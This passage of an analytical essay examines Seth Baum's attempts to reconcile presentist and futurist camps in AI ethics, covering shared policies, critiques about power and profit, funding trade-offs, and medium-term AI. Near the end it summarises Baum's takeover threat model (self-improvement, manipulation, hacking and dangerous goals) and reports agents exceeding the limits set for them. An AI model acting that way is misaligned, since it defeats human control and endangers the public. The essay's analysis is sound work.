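Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, ask for the least agreement. They borrow the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's idea of an *incompletely theorized agreement*, in which people agree on what to do without having to agree on why. Baum invites both factions to see themselves as societalists, whereas Stix and Maas need them only to support the same text. Such agreements could cover audits of algorithms and bans on military uses of AI. Stix and Maas present them as a stopgap and admit that vague wording may achieve little.

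Two rival groups reached an agreement of this kind in November 2025. One had written *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and reaches superintelligence within a few years, and the other had written *AI as Normal Technology*, which argues that AI will change society much more gradually. That September, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) had included a section on why a middle ground between the two was hard to find. Two months later, *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor et al., 2025) set out policies that both groups could support, including transparency from developers, independent audits and a ban on letting AI control critical systems by itself. The example supports Stix and Maas, since the groups still disagreed about how fast AI would change the world. But the agreement was between forecasters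 and did not include critics like Crawford.

### Power and profit

Many critics think the dispute is mostly about power, not time. In May 2023, leading AI scientists and company heads signed a one-sentence statement calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. Sætra and Danaher collected the reactions. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson called the statement "openly regulatory interference". The linguist Emily Bender said the people worried about extinction were "not natural allies" of those working on present harms, and Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres linked their philosophy to eugenics. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* (2024) adds a complaint from the global South that wealthy parties' talk of existential risk attracts more investment to the digital economy while other people bear the burdens.

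If these critics are right, the cooperation Baum proposes would not benefit both sides. Warnings of extinction make a company's product sound immensely powerful and suggest that only its builders understand the danger well enough to write the rules. A presentist who signs a joint statement with such a company strengthens an institution they blame for present harms.

Sætra and Danaher recommend ordinary risk management. Both sides would rate each danger by likelihood and impact, then decide whether to tolerate it, reduce it, transfer it to someone else or stop the activity that causes it. Sætra and Danaher concede that critics who see a sinister agenda are unlikely to take part. A better reply to those critics is to judge each joint measure by its effect on AI companies. An outside auditor with the power to block a release would restrain a company whatever the motives of the people who proposed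 the audit, while a license that only the richest companies can afford would protect them from competition. The critics' suspicion is therefore useful for choosing between joint measures, but it doesn't rule them all out.

Some critics reject the goal of better AI as well as the alliance with futurists. Bender and Muldowney (2026), in *Six Problems With Talking About the "Ethical" or "Responsible" Use of "AI"*, call the hope for responsible use an "untenable middle ground", because they think the problem lies in the systems, the companies and the governments that defer to them. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, also denies that the term refers to any coherent set of technologies, which undercuts Baum's starting point that both factions at least care about AI. People with these views won't help to design better AI, but they might join futurists who want to halt it. Baum thought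 such a drastic measure might need the far-future argument, but these critics would support it without caring about that argument.

Profit is a more direct problem for Baum's new factions, because a company that builds AI to earn money is developing it neither for AI's own sake nor for society's. Baum could answer that his two claims concern what people believe, and that a company can employ people who believe either one. But then his division leaves out the motive that most influences what gets built. Adding a third group, people who develop AI for profit, would give presentists and futurists a more recognizable opponent than the intellectualists. It would also be awkward for futurists who work for AI companies or depend on their money.

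### Scarce money and attention

Baum says that activities serving both sides "require no compromise or other sacrifice". That is true only if each side would have chosen them anyway. Suppose two groups have equal budgets. Spending one budget on a group's favorite project is worth *d* to that group and nothing to the other, while spending it on a shared project is worth *s* to each. If both groups fund the shared project, each gains 2*s*. If each funds its own favorite, each gains *d*. Sharing is therefore better for both when *s* is more than half of *d*.

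With *d* at 10 and *s* at 6, each group gets 12 if both fund the shared project and 10 if both fund their own favorites. But a group gets 16 if it funds its favorite while the other funds the shared project, so each is tempted to do that, and if both do, they end up with 10. Whenever *s* is between half of *d* and *d*, cooperation therefore requires trust or an enforceable promise. Two factions that accuse each other of being a distraction have little trust and little ability to enforce a promise.

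The accusation that talk of existential risk distracts from AI's immediate harms can be partly tested. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read five headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, except for a control group, which read none. All participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes and, in the later experiments, how likely and serious those outcomes were.

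Headlines about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Concern about immediate harms did not consistently fall. In the second experiment, the rated impact of these harms fell by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, just short of statistical significance after correction for multiple tests. In the third and largest experiment, it rose by 0.11 points, too little to distinguish from zero. Every group thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them.

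*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cited this as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true". The experiments support a narrower conclusion, that a few headlines about extinction don't make the public care less about bias or lost jobs. The critics' claim is largely about grants, officials' time and newspaper space, which Hoes and Gilardi did not measure. A foundation with one grant to award has to choose between concerns, even if people can rate all of them as serious in a survey.

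Their results do fit Baum's advice to put near-term AI first when seeking support. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) fits it too. The study tested messages on 1,063 people and found more concern when the subject was jobs, relationships or mental health. However, that concern may not extend to long-term AI. Someone who fears for their job has a reason to support limits on automation, but not necessarily research on controlling a superintelligence.

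### How separate are the researchers?

Roytburg and Miller measured how often the two sides work together. They used keywords and then a language model to select 6,442 papers about AI safety or AI ethics from more than 102,000 at 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. These two fields correspond only roughly to futurism and presentism. Among authors with at least two such papers, 83.1 percent of collaborations were between people in the same field. Only 9.5 percent of the selected papers matched keywords from both fields.

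Other figures in the study make the gap look smaller. About 51 percent of those authors had papers that, taken together, matched keywords from both fields. The best-connected 1 percent of authors lay on 58 percent of the shortest co-author chains between the fields, but this reliance on a few people was nearly as high, at 52.9 percent, when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the field labels at random. Five or fewer co-author links connected 16.9 percent of safety–ethics pairs, less than the 21.5 percent expected by chance. The share was only 15 percent for pairs within ethics, which suggests that ethics researchers are scattered among themselves as well as distant from safety researchers.

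The study shows that researchers mostly write papers with others in their own field, but researchers in different fields can read and use each other's work, or support the same law, without being co-authors. The main results also pool all six years, so they don't show whether the fields have moved closer since Baum proposed his truce.

### A position outside both camps

By late 2026 some researchers were dividing the debate in another way. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a research organization called STABL and charted opinions on two axes, how seriously a person takes AI's power to transform society and how seriously they take the human and institutional obstacles that slow its effects. Many AI company heads score high only on the first, as do some of the industry's strongest critics, who concentrate on slowing the technology.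 People who want to fit AI into existing professions and rules score high only on the second.

Kapoor and colleagues want to take seriously both AI's potential and the obstacles to realizing it. In medicine, for example, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials still take years. The researchers want to ask how regulators could make trials faster, whereas one side of the debate assumes that superintelligence will remove the delay and the other treats the delay as the end of the discussion.

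They are societalists in Baum's sense, but they don't try to reconcile the two camps, because they think both are making a mistake. Still, the defense they favor, *resilience*, is close to a co-benefit. Resilience is the ability of a society to withstand harm and recover from it. A hospital that can keep working without its computers is better prepared for both an ordinary software failure and an attack by an advanced AI system, so presentists and futurists could both fund it. Yudkowsky would not accept resilience as a substitute for prevention, because a society cannot recover from extinction.

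## Is the period between present AI and human-level AI common ground?

Baum's third paper, *Medium-Term Artificial Intelligence and Society* (2020), suggests that the years between today's systems and human-level AI may come early enough to interest presentists and late enough to interest futurists.

### Where the medium term begins and ends

"Medium term" sounds like a matter of dates, but Baum lists six scales on which people place AI:

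- Chronology: the years in which it appears.
- Feasibility: how hard it is to build.
- Certainty: how clear it is that anyone can build it.
- Capability: how much it can do.
- Impact: how strongly it affects the society of its time.
- Urgency: how soon people need to act.

Medium-term AI falls somewhere in the middle of each scale, but the scales needn't agree. Ranking AI by impact is contentious even by itself. Baum assumes that later AI will affect the society of its time more than earlier AI affects its own. Someone who discounts future harms could still rank near-term AI highest, and counting its effects in later periods would also raise its rank.

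Presentists mostly argue from feasibility, certainty and urgency, while futurists mostly argue from capability and impact. Baum draws on both approaches, defining near-term AI by its feasibility and long-term AI by its capability. Near-term AI already exists or is under active development with a clear path to deployment, so it needs no major research breakthrough. Long-term AI has at least human-level general intelligence. Medium-term AI is everything between the two.

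Because the definitions mix scales, they don't set clear dates for the near, medium and long term. Baum's example is the B-52H bomber, which dates from the 1960s and which the US Air Force plans to fly through the 2050s. If engineers gave it a targeting algorithm in 2020 and nobody replaced it, that algorithm would still count as near-term AI more than thirty years later, past the 25 years that Etzioni called the foreseeable horizon. This is plausible, since a 2016 report found that some American nuclear weapon systems still used eight-inch floppy disks from the 1970s. Human-level AI, meanwhile, could arrive within a few years if the earliest expert forecasts are right. If a company had a clear path to deploying a human-level system, that system would be both near-term and long-term under the definitions, and there would be no medium term left.

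An earlier definition relies mainly on AI's effects on society. In *Artificial Intelligence in Strategic Context*, Parson, Re and colleagues (2019) observed that AI so far fits into decisions that people and organizations already make, for example by advising a doctor or a stockbroker. In their middle range, AI works at a much greater scale. It might coordinate more of an economy than any company does now, or steer outcomes that no single actor controls, such as those of a market. People still largely control it, unlike the superintelligence that futurists fear.

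Baum thought this reasonable, but pointed out that near-term AI arguably operates at large scale already and that long-term AI need not escape control. Parson and colleagues also help explain why few people study the middle range. Researchers can observe what present systems do, and they can reason about a superintelligence from the abilities they assume it has, but neither method works well for the systems in between.

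### Overlap or dead zone

The medium-term AI hypothesis is that some intermediate period matters from both the presentist and the futurist perspective. The empirical version is that presentists and futurists would agree on this if they thought about it, and the normative version is that they should agree, given what they value. Baum considers the empirical version more important for ending the dispute, but he argues mainly for the normative one and did not survey either group.

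The hypothesis depends on continuity between present and human-level AI. In the debate over autonomous weapons, Baum wrote that near-term systems could not adequately tell enemy fighters from civilians. Medium-term systems might, so presentists who worry about these weapons have a reason to study the medium term too. Futurists are concerned that the same weapons could feed an arms race toward human-level AI. If such techniques and problems persist until someone builds human-level AI, both camps have something to study. If they don't, presentists may lose interest long before futurists gain any, leaving what Baum calls a "dead zone".

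Baum drew both cases as curves, with presentist interest falling and futurist interest rising roughly exponentially. He offered the curves only as illustrations and said there was no particular basis for their shape, but they help show why the length of the medium term matters. Suppose human-level AI arrives in *T* years, presentist interest in year *t* is e^(−*t*/10), and futurist interest is e^(−(*T* − *t*)/10). Suppose also that each camp is engaged only while its interest is above 0.2. With these invented figures, presentists are engaged for the first 16 years and futurists for the last 16. If *T* is 25, both camps are engaged from about year 9 to year 16. If *T* is 50, neither camp is engaged between about year 16 and year 34.

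Baum allows for an exception if AI needs just one more breakthrough and that breakthrough takes decades, while AI's methods and social problems stay much the same. Presentist interest would then fade more slowly, and even a long medium term could have an overlap.

Without a threshold like the 0.2 in this example, the hypothesis is almost impossible to refute. Baum admits that a "clear" path to deployment is a matter of degree, so presentists will probably have a little interest in systems just beyond the near term. Futurists will have a little interest in almost anything that influences human-level AI. To be useful, the hypothesis needs a minimum level of interest that would get the two camps to work together.

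### Four areas, six years later

Baum found the strongest support for common ground in governance institutions, which can outlast the circumstances that created them. The United Nations Security Council still has the permanent seats set in 1945, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) has operated since 1988. Baum's AI example was the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), which Canada and France had proposed on a model similar to the IPCC's. Its early documents covered privacy, human rights and the future of work but gave no sign of interest in AGI. Baum thought people with long-term concerns could join and widen its scope.

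GPAI started in June 2020, about two weeks after the paper came out, and operated independently for four years. It kept its name when it merged with the AI work of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development in July 2024, but that is a weak kind of durability. Baum's examples also make durability look more common than it is, because he picked bodies that had survived and left out failures such as the League of Nations, the predecessor of the United Nations.

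The wide scope that Baum hoped for is easier to find in newer projects. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Yoshua Bengio chairs, is closer to an IPCC assessment. Its reviewers included the Ada Lovelace Institute, which works largely on AI's present effects on people, and the Centre for the Governance of AI, which grew out of research on long-term AI. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* covers effects on society and loss of control in the same chapter. But an institution can also narrow its scope, as Britain's AI Safety Institute did in February 2025, when the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and announced that it would not focus on bias. Baum's verdict therefore holds better for governance as a subject than for any particular institution.

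Baum found ambiguous support in collective action, which here means getting rival developers not to cut corners. He considered three remedies from research on shared resources. Governments can regulate, but he thought countries would refuse to give up sovereignty to a strong global regime. Private owners can protect a resource by charging for access, which is difficult with software. Makers of advanced chips could restrict access to hardware, but most of the benefit would go to others. Developers can organize themselves, and Baum cited the Partnership on AI, an association of companies and nonprofits that had recently recruited Baidu as its first Chinese member.

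Baidu left in June 2020. Some later promises have held up better. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, leading developers promised to publish thresholds for intolerable risk. Meta did so in February 2025, although the Center for AI Policy, in *Meta's Frontier AI Framework* (2025), criticized "concerning omissions and ambiguities". In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each limited the release of a model with strong hacking abilities and offered access to selected governments, according to Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026). This may have required little sacrifice, since a major attack using either model would have hurt its developer.

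Reporting their own failures is a harder test of companies' cooperation. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* notes that OpenAI did not report an incident involving RubyGems, a public repository of software packages, and has not said whether it told the European Union's AI Office about a breach in Australia. LawAI thinks unclear law may be part of the reason. The US government has also relied on companies' consent. X-Risk Daily describes a 2026 executive order under which developers can voluntarily submit models with dangerous hacking abilities for evaluation before release. Cooperation has continued, but mostly where companies give up little, so Baum's verdict of "ambiguous" still seems right.

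Baum left the question open for corporate development because the answer depended on what he calls *AGI profit–R&D synergy*, which exists when research toward AGI also yields short-term profit. Companies then don't have to choose between pursuing AGI and making money soon, because each advance helps pay for the next. They also have more to lose from regulation, and Baum feared that they might respond by funding doubt about AI's dangers, as tobacco companies had done about the link between smoking and cancer.

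In *Assessing the Risk of Takeover Catastrophe from Large Language Models*, Baum (2024) described the business models behind language models as tenuous and their losses as significant, so language models were not yet a clear case of this synergy. Investors have backed them anyway, and by mid-2026 Anthropic had raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion and filed to go public, according to X-Risk Daily.

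A high valuation isn't short-term profit, so it doesn't meet Baum's definition. But the financial pressure he worried about still exists, because investors will pay for profits they expect later. A better definition would include expected profits. Whether the pressure makes AI less safe depends partly on the customers. CNAS (2026), a national security think tank, expects governments and businesses to be more cautious buyers than consumers, who often know less about the risks. It also warns that outsiders may have trouble seeing how AI companies use their own models.

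Evidence from militaries gave the hypothesis some support. They have long funded AI research, they plan decades ahead, and some of their advisers had already studied AGI. Baum thought they could even advocate caution, because they want to avoid unintended consequences on the battlefield. A 2017 study for the Pentagon raised concerns about the "ilities", such as reliability and accountability. But Baum expected this caution to depend on peace. He cited Larry Schuette of the Office of Naval Research, who recalled that the United States opposed unrestricted submarine warfare until the attack on Pearl Harbor on 7 December 1941. Schuette suggested that whether the country would go on opposing autonomous weapons likewise depended on whether it was "December eighth or December sixth".

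In 2026, the AI company Anthropic asked the Pentagon for assurances that the military would not use its model Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon would not accept those limits and designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

Annett and Giordano (2026) report in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* that Under Secretary Emil Michael thought the Pentagon had used too little AI and wanted rapid adoption throughout the department. The dispute weakens Baum's hope that militaries will urge caution, but it strengthens his hypothesis because it involved both surveillance and weapons, which concern presentists, and control of the most capable models, which concerns futurists.

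### Has the medium term already passed?

Baum defined his periods in 2019 and 2020, and noted that their boundaries would move. Much of what was then medium-term AI is now ordinary. X-Risk Daily reported that in 2026 an OpenAI model disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The question is how far such models still are from human-level general intelligence.

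In later work, Baum instead examines how close AI systems are to being able to take over the world. His 2024 assessment lists six capabilities that a takeover might require: improving one's own intelligence, strategic planning, manipulating people, hacking, developing technology and producing economic value. A seventh characteristic is dangerous goals. In simplified form, the risk is *P* × *K*, so it is near zero if either factor is. *P* is the chance that AI is able to take over, which depends on the six capabilities. *K* is the chance that an AI with that ability would use it and cause a catastrophe, which depends on its goals.

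Baum found large gaps in the capabilities of models at the time. GPT-4, for example, struggled to write sentences that still made sense with their words in reverse order, which the researchers who tested it attributed partly to poor planning. According to the summary now on Baum's website, the paper found that models fell short on all seven characteristics, but in the paper itself he was less certain about goals and gave reasons to think a model capable of takeover might well have dangerous ones. He advised governments to watch for warning signs and take stronger measures if any appeared.

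In 2024 Baum saw a gap between models that helped people hack and models that could hack by themselves. In April 2026 Anthropic said its Claude Mythos Preview could "surpass all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting software flaws, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026). The Bank for International Settlements' *A Mythos moment?* (2026) warned that the costs of AI in cybersecurity may favor attackers. In August LawAI joined a Washington think tank to discuss recent containment failures, in which AI agents had exceeded the limits set for them. An agent can exceed its limits while pursuing its assigned task, so such failures are better evidence of a higher *P* than of a higher *K*.

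Baum also wrote in 2024 that he would be much more concerned if language models did most of the leading research on language models. At the time, companies were driving progress with huge investments in computing power and with better hardware and software. The Erdős result is original research by a model, but in mathematics, so it doesn't by itself show that this warning sign has appeared.

Baum has remained skeptical that AI will take over soon. In an April 2025 commentary, he relied on the theory that language models are "bags of heuristics", or large collections of rules of thumb without a coherent understanding of the world. In an April 2026 commentary, he reported mixed progress and set out a strategy for difficult American politics, and in another that July, he discussed cybersecurity incidents and the policy response. That month he still called takeover unlikely, with "some worrying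 uncertainty". The theory is less reassuring about hacking than about takeover, because a large enough collection of rules of thumb could find a flaw in a bank's software without understanding much else.

Whether human-level AI is close depends on how general it has to be. Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematical proofs, and its performance on open-ended ones. Baum cites a 2021 study in which experts disagreed over whether deep learning, the method behind today's models, could handle every type of intelligence. The surveys in his 2020 paper gave dates for human-level AI that spanned many decades, and he suspected that nobody is an expert on that question. Progress since then makes the latest dates less convincing but doesn't indicate a particular year. The medium term could therefore last a few more years or a few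 more decades.

The medium term could also end at different times depending on whether it is measured by AI's capability or its impact. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* argues that speed limits apply at each stage between inventing a method and spreading it through the economy. If so, the medium term could end soon by capability but continue for decades by impact. Parson and colleagues' definition already fits much of the situation in late 2026, when AI works at large scale but people still mostly control it.

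A short medium term makes a dead zone less likely. In the earlier example, both camps pay attention the whole time if human-level AI is less than 16 years away. Models that are good at hacking concern presentists because banks and hospitals have to defend themselves now, and futurists because hacking is one of the abilities a takeover might require. But less time makes it harder to use this common ground. Parson and colleagues describe a familiar problem with new technology. At first people know too little about its effects to manage them, and by the time they know enough, powerful groups have an interest in leaving it alone. AI's effects are still far from clear, and a company that investors value at $965 billion is already such a group.
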